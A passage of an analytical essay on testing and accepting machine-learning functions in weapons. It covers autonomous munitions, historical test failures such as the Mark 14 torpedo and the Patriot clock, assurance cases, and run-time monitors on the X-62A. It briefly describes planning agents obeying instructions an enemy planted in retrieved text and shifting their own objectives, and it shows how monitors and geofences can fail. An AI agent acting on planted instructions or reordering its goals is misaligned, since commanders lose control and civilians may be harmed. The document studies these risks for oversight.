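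The average can even improve as harm increases. A model that strikes one hospital has an average casualty value of 210. If it also strikes ten bridges, the total rises to 260 but the average drops to about 24. An army that used this benchmark should therefore also look at total harm. The count of civilian targets is the most useful measure, because any panel would judge a strike on a refugee camp to be wrong.

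### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has a more ambitious programme called *ASIMOV* (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). It aims to measure "objectively and quantitatively" how ethically difficult a use of autonomy is and how ready a system is for it. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked researchers to break ethical values down into parts, find ways to quantify them and build a prototype evaluation system.

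DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December, each for a different approach. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller describes a two-phase, 24-month programme and compares the intended scale to the technology readiness levels that engineers use to rate an invention's maturity. On that schedule, the work should finish around the end of 2026. A search found no published results.

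Difficulty is easier to measure than readiness. Researchers could measure difficulty without knowing any right answers, for example by recording how evenly experts split on a scenario. To measure readiness, somebody has to judge whether the system handled the scenario well, and nobody can do that with authority for the scenarios that split the experts most evenly, which are the most difficult ones by this measure.

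### Whether a machine may make the judgement

For proportionality, the lack of an oracle seems to support the ICRC's position that people must make the legal judgement themselves:

1. An army should not rely on a machine for a judgement unless tests can show that it judges well.
2. No test can show this for excess, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with.
3. So an army should not leave the judgement of excess to a machine.

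The second step applies to people too. De Wijze and colleagues' results imply that no exam could certify an officer's judgement of what is excessive either, yet armies rely on officers. Defenders of the ICRC's position can answer that an officer can give reasons, and that a court can punish an officer whose decision no reasonable commander would have made. As Marco Sassòli, a law professor whom Drinkall quotes, puts it, "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". This is a good reason to keep a person responsible for the decision, but better test results would not answer it because it concerns accountability rather than accuracy.

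As a compromise, people could make the judgement before launch and build it into conservative limits. A commander might decide that destroying any enemy tank in the valley justifies a small risk to people outdoors but none to people in buildings. For moving targets, the American method lets analysts draw the weapon's danger radius around each building near the target's route. The munition could carry these circles on its map and be programmed not to dive inside them. Unlike the judgement of excess, this rule has a complete specification, and testers can check it in thousands of simulations.

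The limits are valid only if the commander's assumptions hold. If the enemy begins to retreat ten minutes after launch, destroying another tank may no longer justify any civilian deaths, but the munition will still apply the old limit. The commander also needs a second limit for the whole attack, because 19 strikes that each risk one civilian death could kill 19 civilians in total. Short flights and a small area reduce both problems.

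Others think machines could help estimate harm and might do it better than people. This is plausible, since human analysts have worked with poor data. Garlasco recalled using old census figures for Iraq in 2003, and suggested that current mobile phone data could show when people are near a target. Software could also update an estimate in the seconds before a dive, when no analyst has time to. Testers can check whether software does better by giving it and human analysts the same information about past strikes, then comparing both sets of predictions with the number of people who died.

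Better estimates would not always mean fewer strikes. Defense Daily reports the argument that recalibration would give commanders more freedom where current estimates are too high and would correct the error where they are too low. Even if the software reported exactly three deaths at the bakery, someone would still have to decide whether attacking the bridge justified those deaths.

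## Which old testing lessons hold and which failures are new

Many of the difficulties described so far, such as unreliable ground truth and unrepresentative tests, also affected weapons without learned software. Armies need new test methods only where existing ones fall short. Where people failed to apply methods that would have worked, armies need the money, time and discipline to apply them.

### A criterion for novelty

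A failure pattern is new only if testers would have missed it after carrying out the classical procedure fully and honestly. In that procedure, testers start with a requirement and a specification, try the weapon in the conditions of its intended use, and compare the results with an independent measurement. Engineers find and repair the cause of each failure, and the testers check the repair. They repeat the whole procedure when the weapon or its use changes.

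"Fully" here covers only the tests that a competent tester could have named beforehand, given what people knew at the time, because after an accident somebody can always name a test that would have prevented it. "Honestly" means that testers report bad results and investigate evidence that contradicts good ones.

Few programmes have met this standard. In an analysis of more than 60 reported cases, GAO found that test sites did not always represent the places where troops would use the weapon, that testers did not always set objectives and criteria, and that some reports lacked complete or accurate data. The criterion therefore compares learned functions with a standard of testing that older weapons seldom received, so few failures count as new. This strictness is useful because a better theory of neural networks would not prevent some failures, such as a recogniser failing in snow because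 nobody paid for winter flights.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's newest mass-produced submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War. Its Mark 6 exploder sensed how a ship's hull disturbed the earth's magnetic field, and was meant to detonate the warhead under the keel, where ships have no armour. The Navy saw the exploder sink a target only once before the war, though accounts of the testing differ. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, a torpedo with this exploder sank a submarine hulk with the first shot on 8 May 1926, and the Navy never ran another such destructive test before the war. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* counts two live shots that year, one of which passed under the hulk without exploding.

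Most other tests took place at one magnetic latitude, although a hull's signal varies with latitude, as the U.S. Naval Institute explains. Submariners believed that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded too early in combat, while the Bureau estimated no more than 2%. In July 1943 Admiral Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet's submarines and destroyers to switch off the magnetic feature.

This failure is not new by the criterion, because anyone who knew how the exploder worked could have listed latitude among the test conditions. Admiral Blandy, the Bureau's chief, came to a similar view during the war and ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had been tested in conditions as close to battle as possible.

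The Mark 14 also ran about 10 feet deeper than its crews set it, and testers missed this for a reason closer to the problems of learned functions. They measured depth with a water-pressure recorder, but the pressure at the recorder's position differed from the pressure at the torpedo's true depth. The torpedo's own depth control was also badly placed and had the same error, so the two instruments agreed. Testers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, and the holes did not match the recorded depths, but they discounted the net results. A recogniser that repeats its labellers' mistakes gets an inflated score for the same reason when it is tested against their labels.

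Another warning came in 1938, when a destroyer command in California reported that torpedoes fired in 90 feet of water had surfaced with mud on their heads. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling. Meanwhile, the Bureau had raised the warhead's charge in steps from 507 to 668 pounds. This changed how the torpedo ran, and the practice heads used in most tests no longer matched the real warheads.

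### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the system's clock, which counted tenths of a second since startup. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer converted this count into another number format, and its 24-bit registers lost a little precision each time. The error grew in proportion to the running time and shifted the range gate in which the radar looked for its target.

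| Hours since start | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target lay outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Army designed the Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place, so tests based on that plan might never have revealed the problem. But in Saudi Arabia and Israel the batteries stayed in place, and a change of use calls for new tests. An endurance run would have exposed the error, and the Army carried one out only after the war. Two weeks before the strike, it had received Israeli recordings showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Because the error was proportional to time, officials could have calculated that the shift would reach 50%, the point at which tracking fails, after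 about 20 hours. They didn't make that calculation and assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. They warned about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The corrected software arrived at Dhahran the day after the strike.

### Friendly aircraft classed as missiles

In March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot system identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. Its programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as it began its descent,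 and it gave no reply because its identification equipment had a fault unknown to the crew. The Patriot's operators had learned to trust the system, and they fired after having about a minute to decide.

The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Testers could have found the overlap on paper by comparing the criteria with the flight paths of friendly aircraft coming in to land. They also had reason to doubt the identification system that served as the safeguard. The Defense Science Board (2005), a group of Pentagon advisers, noted that it had already performed badly in many training exercises.

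The Board also gave figures that show this is a base-rate problem. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000, it would still have labelled about four friendly aircraft as missiles, compared with nine real ones. Patriots actually fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people.

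### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was a radar-directed gun that the US Army wanted for shooting down helicopters and low-flying aircraft. Adam (1987), in *The Sergeant York gun*, relates its most famous failure, in which the radar mistook a latrine fan for a helicopter's rotor. He attributes the story to news reports and warns that not all the published stories about the gun are necessarily true. The account is unconfirmed but plausible, because a radar that looks for the motion of rotating blades could also respond to a fan. The incident reportedly took place at a test site, so if it happened, testing exposed the fault.

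The official record describes a different failure. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) reports that the gun met or exceeded 141 of the 163 specifications checked in production tests. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 shortfalls particularly significant, including some in target detection. The Army had been buying the gun for years before the first attempt to test it on a realistic battlefield ended in mid-1985. The Pentagon's operational test director judged it ineffective for air defence and only slightly better than existing weapons. The defense secretary cancelled it after 64 of a planned 614 had been delivered.

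Realistic testing found the problem late. The Army's operational testers had listed many deficiencies earlier, but GAO's *The Army Needs More Comprehensive Evaluations* (1984) found that they had not analysed what fielding the gun with those deficiencies would mean. The contractor's warranty didn't help either, because it covered the specifications under controlled conditions, not performance in the field. None of these problems arose from a flaw in the classical procedure.

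### Three candidates for a new failure

All four cases are old by the criterion. Learned functions offer three better candidates.

The first new failure is a defect whose cause cannot be located. If a munition reports buses with luggage on the roof as troop carriers, a thorough range test can reveal the error, so the symptom poses no new problem. Engineers have also faced symptoms they couldn't explain before. In August 1942 the Navy told its submarines that the Mark 14 torpedo ran 10 feet too deep, although nobody yet knew why. Crews set it 10 feet shallower and got good results because the error was much the same from shot to shot.

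A recogniser has no single correction of this kind. Developers can add pictures of buses with luggage to the training set, and testers can confirm that the new version handles fresh examples, but they cannot work out which related scenes still cause the error, such as buses with bicycles on the roof. With the Patriot, once engineers had found the faulty conversion, they could calculate the error for any running time, even ones nobody had tried. A team that finds, repairs and retests a recogniser's fault in the classical way may still approve a network in which much of the fault remains. This problem is new, although the phrase "no locatable cause" exaggerates it. Developers can sometimes trace a fault to wrong labels, but they still cannot work out how far it extends.

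Older weapons offer a closer precedent for equal scores that hide different behaviour. Because of underspecification, two networks trained on the same images can score alike in an ordinary test but behave differently in snow. The Navy knew that torpedoes of one design varied, and it sent each one to the fleet with a log of its own results on the range. Testing the exact network that the army will field, in every condition where it will be used, would likewise reveal the difference in snow. Copies of a network also vary less than torpedoes of one design, because their weights are identical. The old lesson holds, but following it requires more testing when developers retrain often, because each version needs its own tests.

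Two networks can miss the same number of tanks, even in snow, but miss different ones. A requirement that sets only a rate cannot distinguish between them, just as it could not distinguish between two missiles with the same hit rate.

Older systems also gave confident labels to unknown objects, but engineers could read the rule behind each label and work out what else would satisfy it. In 2003 the Patriot displayed the Tornado with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, and a radar warning receiver can match an unfamiliar radar to the wrong entry in its threat library. The latrine fan is a similar case, since anyone who knew that the gun's radar looked for rotating blades could have listed other things that rotate.

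Nobody can make such a list for the munition, because nobody knows exactly which features its recogniser uses. Testers can try every type of civilian vehicle they can think of and still miss one that the recogniser classifies as a tank, even if it looks nothing like a tank to a person. This failure is new, and language models have a version of it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark on which models invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94% of the time. An agent with this fault might describe the equipment of an enemy brigade that doesn't exist. Newer models may do better, so an army would have to measure the rate for its own model.

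Both new patterns arise because people cannot read the rule a network has learned the way engineers can read the conventional software that Butler and Finelli wrote about.

### Which lessons carry over

The table sorts the results.

| Result | Lesson or pattern | Older case | For the learned munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries over unchanged | Check the measuring instrument against one that cannot share its errors | The torpedo's depth recorder | Check a sample of labels against close-up photographs |
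| Carries over unchanged | Complete realistic tests before production | Sergeant York | Let ordinary troops use it against decoys before the army buys thousands |
| Carries over unchanged | Give users limits they can act on | The warning about "very long run times" | State the highest permitted ratio of civilian to armoured vehicles |
| Carries over unchanged | Judge false alarms against the expected traffic | Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties | Count the civilian vehicles in the valley |
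| Carries over but costs more | Test in all conditions of use | The exploder's magnetic latitude | No theory lists the conditions that matter |
| Carries over but costs more | Test again after a change | Heavier torpedo warheads | Retraining can alter any answer |
| Carries over but costs more | Test the individual article | The log supplied with each torpedo | Networks with equal scores can behave differently |
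| No close precedent | Faults whose extent nobody can work out | Nearest: the Patriot clock, whose error engineers could calculate | A repair may leave related errors in place |
| No close precedent | Confident labels for objects nobody could have predicted | Nearest: the Patriot's missile criteria, which engineers could read | Unlisted objects may trigger an attack |

The extra testing can be expensive. The Navy knew from physics that latitude mattered, so a few firings in different oceans would have revealed much about the exploder. A shadow across a turret may affect the recogniser, but testers have to sample many scenes to find that out. The requirement for 40 civilian vehicle types already called for 6,000 independent scenes. Lack of money for testing is an old problem, but an army that can't afford this many scenes may still have to narrow the conditions in which it uses the weapon.

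### The case for continuity

At a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, David Helmer of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory argued that the goals and needs of testing are "not fundamentally changed" for AI. He thinks many of the problems already exist in today's systems, and that although AI may make them worse and some methods will have to change, testers must still identify and reduce risks. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) records the session.

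Past weapons programmes give his view a good deal of support. Even missing specifications have a precedent, since a GAO review of mission-critical defence software found ill-defined and changing requirements. It also found tests against inaccurate models and programmes that skipped tests of the whole system. The Sergeant York entered production with too little operational testing, and GAO found the same problem in the B-1B bomber and two missiles.

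Helmer's main concern, the people who use the system, is also an old one. He and his colleagues point out that a system whose AI is 95% reliable may perform worse than one whose AI is 90% reliable if users find the more reliable AI's mistakes harder to correct. Operational testers have always had to judge the weapon and its crew together. AI makes this harder because testing it typically takes a very large number of cases, while testers may find only a few dozen people to take part.

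The Department of Defense's February guidebook supports applying the old testing lessons to the munition's arming software but not to its recogniser. It calls rule-based AI, in which people write the rules, "just software". But it treats machine learning as the kind of AI that may require changes in test strategy, planning and execution, and says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

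### Eight assumptions about the system under test

The opposing view is that the aims of testing may be unchanged, but tests no longer justify the conclusions people draw from them. At the same session in Seoul, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army said that traditional assurance models, which often prescribe inputs, may be inadequate for AI because it is dynamic and unpredictable. Kane and Chaudhry write that generative models make "test now, deploy forever" obsolete because they do many tasks and change constantly. This overstates the contrast with older weapons, which also changed. The U.S. Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the 1990–91 Gulf conflict.

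Richard and colleagues make the most systematic case. They extracted their 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test. They identified eight assumptions and believe that agents weaken all of them. They deliberately left out classical machine learning, so the column on the frozen recogniser extends their analysis to a system they did not study.

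| Assumption | What testers take for granted | Frozen recogniser | Military planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can divide behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Doubtful: similar images can get different answers | Fails: similar actions can have very different consequences |
| Specifiable inputs | They know when designing the test what inputs the system will receive | Holds for the type of input, a camera image | Fails: the agent chooses some of its own sources |
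| Fixed connections | They know every tool and platform the system will exchange data with | Holds | Weak: tools and other agents may join later |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Holds for recorded images | Weak: each step shapes the next |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Holds until the surroundings or the enemy change | Fails if the agent's memory builds up |
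| Stable objective | The goal stays the same from test design to the end of the task | Holds | Weak: the agent may reorder its priorities |
| Composability | A part behaves in the whole system as it did alone | Partly holds: the flight software affects what the camera sees | Weak: sound outputs can conflict |
| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | Depends on the radio link and the time available | Weak: the agent is opaque, adapts and delegates |

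Their example of the first assumption is an agent that allocates forces and proposes two unit reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who put both in the class "unit reassignments" and tested only one could miss the dangerous one.

The second assumption fails for their agent that maintains a picture of the situation at sea. It chooses which ships and aircraft to query based on gaps in that picture. If testers change the weather, the agent may query different sources, and the testers then can't tell whether the weather or the change of sources made the picture worse. The agent may also obey instructions that an enemy has planted in the text it retrieves. This failure is new, because a decoy can mislead a conventional missile but can't give it new orders.

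Some of the other assumptions had already failed for older weapons. The Patriot at Dhahran ran the same software in its hundredth hour as in its first, but its stored count of time had grown, so evidence from a short test no longer applied. The Sergeant York's contractors had to use mature, proven subsystems, yet combining them caused significant technical difficulties. Agents make both problems harder. Restarting a Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and removed its timing error, whereas wiping an agent's memory also removes information that its users need.

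By this criterion, the best candidates for new failures in agents involve unbounded behaviour, inputs that the agent selects, and objectives that shift during a task. The evidence for them is still weak. The 240 practices show what testers assume but not how often agents violate those assumptions. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the strain from the properties of agents and have no experiments to confirm it. They also saw only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

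For the frozen recogniser, most of the assumptions hold at least partly. The clearest exception is bounded behaviour, which also underlies the two new patterns in the earlier table. Helmer is therefore closer to the truth about recognisers, while Richard and colleagues are probably closer about agents. This supports a recommendation in *Safe and Effective* (2025), by the Washington research group CNAS, that the Pentagon identify systems by the characteristics that raise new concerns instead of by a broad definition of AI. A template recogniser could then go through ordinary software testing, while a neural network doing the same job would need additional methods.

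## What evidence could justify accepting a learned weapons function

Testers will never have a complete specification of what the munition's recogniser should report, or an oracle for everything its camera may see, but somebody must still decide whether troops may use it. Richard and colleagues note that this authority typically sits outside the test organisation and weighs test results alongside operational need, cost and schedule. Refusing the munition also has consequences, because the infantry would then attack the tanks with something else, perhaps artillery whose shells scatter across the same road.

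### An assurance case for the munition

An assurance case sets out the grounds for such a decision. It consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose building one for each of the Pentagon's AI systems. The top-level claim is always that the system will do its job at an acceptable risk for its whole service life, as long as users keep it "within its defined scope". Nobody can test that claim directly, so a programme has to break it into smaller claims. A search found no published assurance case for a munition, but part of one might look like this:

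- Claim: In summer daylight, inside a marked part of the valley and within 30 minutes of launch, version 3 of the munition will dive on fewer than 1% of the civilian vehicles it passes.
- Evidence: Testers filmed 400 independent passes over civilian vehicles in similar valleys last summer. Version 3 reported no targets, so its false alarm rate was below about 0.75% with 95% confidence.
- Argument: The tests resembled the planned use closely enough for the same limit to apply there.

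Most of the difficulty lies in the argument that connects test evidence to use in the field. Richard and colleagues point out that test evidence comes from a particular test article, under particular conditions, at sampled points, using particular measures. The argument has to show that each of these corresponds to conditions in the field.

| What must correspond | For the munition | How the army could support it |
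|---|---|---|
| Article tested | The fielded munition has the same weights and computer | Compare the files and replay stored footage |
| Conditions | Troops launch it only in summer daylight over the marked area | Build the limits into the launch software |
| Sampled points | The vehicles filmed last summer are like those in the valley on the day | Survey the traffic, which may change before the attack |
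| Measure | False reports in the test are what would cause wrong dives in use | Fly complete missions with an inert warhead |

The weakest link is the sample of vehicles. People fleeing a battle may drive farm machines that nobody filmed. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that an assurance case can overestimate safety if it ignores use outside the tested scope. For the munition, let *b* be the upper limit on the false alarm rate for vehicles like those tested, *o* the share of vehicles unlike them, and *u* the false alarm rate for those unlike vehicles. Then

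overall false alarm rate ≤ (1 − *o*)*b* + *ou*

Suppose 5% of the vehicles are unlike those tested and the munition attacks 40% of them, as it did with the combine harvesters. The limit rises to about 2.7%, so the evidence no longer supports the claim. Testing ten times as many ordinary vehicles would lower it only to about 2.1%. Reducing the share of unfamiliar vehicles to 0.5% would lower it to about 0.95%, just low enough to support the claim. In this example, the army gains more by controlling where and when the munition flies than by running more trials.

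Separate pieces of evidence don't simply add up. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without checking whether one cause could undermine several pieces, or whether they hold under different conditions. Components can also behave differently together than they do alone. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, a malicious user obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two language models, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

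### A narrower operating envelope

With a narrow operating envelope, the army restricts the weapon to conditions that testers have covered, instead of relying on them to cover wherever troops will use it, as in the classical procedure.

According to the ICRC, armed forces already restrict how they use most autonomous weapons. They typically use them only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them. The ICRC wants a treaty to require limits on target type, duration, scale and area.

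Each limit on the munition would reduce a different source of error. If the army allowed attacks only on tanks, the munition would be less likely to attack a bus that looks like a troop carrier. A smaller area would be easier for scouts to watch, and a shorter flight would leave less time for the traffic to change. If 12 new civilian vehicles enter the area every hour, a 30-minute flight will meet about six that the scouts never counted, and a ten-minute flight will meet about two.

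Richard and colleagues take the idea of an envelope partly from self-driving cars, whose developers state the weather, road types and speeds under which a car may drive itself. They caution that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance and that the enemy will try to change it. The people who write an envelope can also overlook a condition that affects the network. For example, "summer daylight" includes evenings with long shadows, but the testers may have filmed only at noon.

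### Hard-coded limits and run-time monitors

Engineers can also surround a learned function with ordinary software that they can check, such as code that enforces the rule against diving outside a marked area. A run-time monitor, a program that watches the system during the mission, might end the flight when the light gets too poor.

A monitor needs its own specification, which has to define, for example, how dark is too dark. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a hazard analysis of a neural-network flight controller with a monitor, uses separate criteria for aircraft spacing, jet wash and smooth flight. Engineers can express these criteria as distances and accelerations, but they can't do this for a monitor that cancels dives on civilian vehicles. That monitor would have to recognise civilian vehicles, which the recogniser is already supposed to do.

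Limits also depend on correct inputs. If enemy jamming shifts the munition's satellite position reading by 2 kilometres, the munition may strike a village outside the permitted area even though its software applied the area limit correctly.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a protective layer on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out flight software. Their program repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. From this it calculates a safety margin *h*, which is zero when the turn would only just keep the aircraft within its limits. It then blends two commands:

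command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

*λ* = e^(−*βh*)

The engineers choose the positive number *β*, which determines how early the program intervenes. Far from any limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot flies freely. At the limit, *λ* is 1 and the backup command takes over.

A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits a software monitor enforced on altitude, position and g-force during five flights in September 2024. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points. But the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the monitor restricted only the g-force it commanded and the aircraft overshot the command. Whether the monitor failed depends on whether its specification covers the command or the force on the pilot. Its mathematical guarantee rests on a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and neglects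 wind. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined similar limits with a neural-network controller, but only in simulation.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

Learned control policies, which the Air Force calls AI agents, have flown the X-62A since December 2022. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School, called the agents "completely unproven", yet the school rated every flight test low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The safety trips and the pilot supported that limited claim, so no one had to show that the agents were reliable.

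AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports 12 flight tests that December and says that the safety trips let engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Gray said in Fortune (2024) that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". The agents consistently beat human pilots in the simulations, but these left out an important requirement. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. The team added these rules before live flights.

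In September 2023 agents flew dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. They began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes, coming as close as 2,000 feet. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights, but does not say how often automatic safety systems tripped. Officials withheld the win-loss record, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The commandant of the USAF Test Pilot School said at the time that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

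In autumn 2025 at least five agents flew against simulated missiles in a project called Have Remy. Aerospace America reports that the team wanted to test whether skills learned in simplified, randomised simulations would carry over to a real aircraft, not measure how often the agents escaped. Participants agreed that the skills did. In one run, an agent that needed to go left banked right and pushed the nose down, leaving the crew floating in their seats. Without a specification for evasion, it is hard to say whether this was a mistake. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and says that engineers corrected and reloaded the code within hours. Testers can't pool results from before and after such a correction.

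*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A had not yet used real-world sensors or faced contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes flights in April 2026 that began to close this gap, in which agents used a live infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. Even if these were 27 successes in 27 independent attempts, the failure rate could still be about 10%.

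The munition could adopt only part of this protection. It carries no safety pilot, and the X-62A's limits cover only how an aircraft moves. Such limits would not prevent the munition from attacking a bus instead of a troop carrier, because it can dive on either at the same speed and angle.

### Staged fielding

Classical acceptance ends in one decision to field the weapon. With staged fielding, the army makes several smaller decisions and collects evidence in service between them. The munition could first fly without a warhead while analysts check its reports. Operators could then confirm every dive. The munition would attack without confirmation only after that stage, and at first only where there are no civilians.

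Success at one stage may be weak evidence of success at the next. Attacks in an area without civilians, for example, provide no evidence about whether the function would attack a civilian bus. Operators' approvals are also weak evidence once approving has become a habit. Richard and colleagues warn that this habit raises approval rates, just as improvements to the system do, and they recommend recording every rejection with its reason. Testers could also plant false targets in training missions. If operators approved 12 of 20, the army would know not to treat their other approvals as proof that the targets were real.

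### Evidence that expires

Testers traditionally treat a result as valid until somebody changes the weapon or its use. Richard and colleagues suggest attaching expiry conditions to the evidence and making a named owner responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the munition, the evidence might expire when developers retrain the network, the first snow falls or a new camera arrives, or after six months even if none of these happens. Richard and colleagues also describe change control plans, which authorise a limited range of modifications in advance, and rules for reopening approval when measured behaviour shifts.

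Nobody yet knows how large a shift should trigger a new test, and a badly chosen baseline can hide a gradual shift. Suppose a monitor compares each week's false alarm rate with the previous week's and ignores increases below 10%. It will never flag a rate that grows by 5% a week, although that rate will double in about 14 weeks. Comparing each week's rate with the original test results would catch the increase. But commanders may extend an expiry date when they need the weapon, much as officials reportedly ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence before the Minab strike.

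### Narrower claims for agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues conclude that publicly documented test methods can't support broad claims about how such systems behave. They think four narrower claims could be supported if the methods mature. The table applies these claims to the hypothetical agent that proposes search areas.

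| Recoverable claim | For the search-area agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission envelope | The army trusts it only to propose areas in one sector | Enemy deception inside that sector |
| Correctness judged over the whole trajectory | Testers can detect that it skipped the list of protected sites, even if its final proposal looks good | Whether it used the list sensibly |
| Executable run-time constraints | Software blocks any area that contains a listed hospital | Hospitals missing from the list |
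| Measured run-to-run variance | On a fixed task, 95% of runs stay within stated limits | Tasks unlike those tested |

None of these claims establishes that the agent proposes good areas. As Richard and colleagues note, a mission goal in ordinary language is less precise than the properties engineers can prove, so constraints work better for a mission's limits than for its purpose. Envelopes and run-time constraints are at least as useful for the munition's frozen recogniser as for the agent, because run-to-run variance matters less there.

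### Whether larger samples are enough

Some would say that learned functions need only more of the usual testing. A random sample gives a valid limit on the error rate even if testers don't understand the network. If the sample comes from the conditions of use, it will contain unforeseen vehicles in proportion to how often they appear. Thousands of independent scenes are expensive, but an army that plans to buy thousands of munitions may be able to afford them.

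Testers can't draw a random sample from a future war, and the enemy will change the conditions once the munition appears. All weapons testing extrapolates, but testers can use physics to work out how far to extrapolate for the battery, and they have no such theory for the recogniser. Larger samples are enough where an army can both sample and control the conditions, such as in a valley it has sealed off, but the army is then claiming only that the munition works under those conditions.

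### Accepting only bounded claims

The best argument for accepting only bounded claims is that testers can check them without a complete specification or an explanation of the network. Suppose the claim is that version 3 of a munition attacks fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles inside its envelope. If it attacks four of the next 100, the claim is in serious doubt and the army has a reason to withdraw the munition.

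A munition restricted to summer daylight and nearly empty valleys may hardly be worth buying, but the army can find this out before it signs the contract. A more serious objection is that armed forces loosen such limits under the pressure of war. The ICRC already sees a trend towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what, they use autonomous weapons. Hard-coded limits help because troops can't waive them in the field, although the army can still order new software. Claims limited to set conditions therefore justify acceptance only if somebody outside the fighting unit can enforce those conditions.

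### Ruling some functions out

Others think armies should refuse certain functions altogether. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It is particularly concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation. It objects mainly on legal grounds, because it doubts that users can control the effects of such weapons. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) calls for a moratorium on using generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, the false content it invents.

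This argument does not rule out all learned functions. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), Cummings calls generative and agentic AI highly unsuitable for weapons but recommends rigorous governance and testing of AI-enabled weapons over outright bans.

As an argument about testing, the case for refusal runs as follows:

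1. An army should accept a function only if evidence supports a claim about how it will behave in use.
2. If a function keeps changing or chooses its own inputs, test results don't show how it will behave later.
3. So no feasible test can justify accepting such a function.

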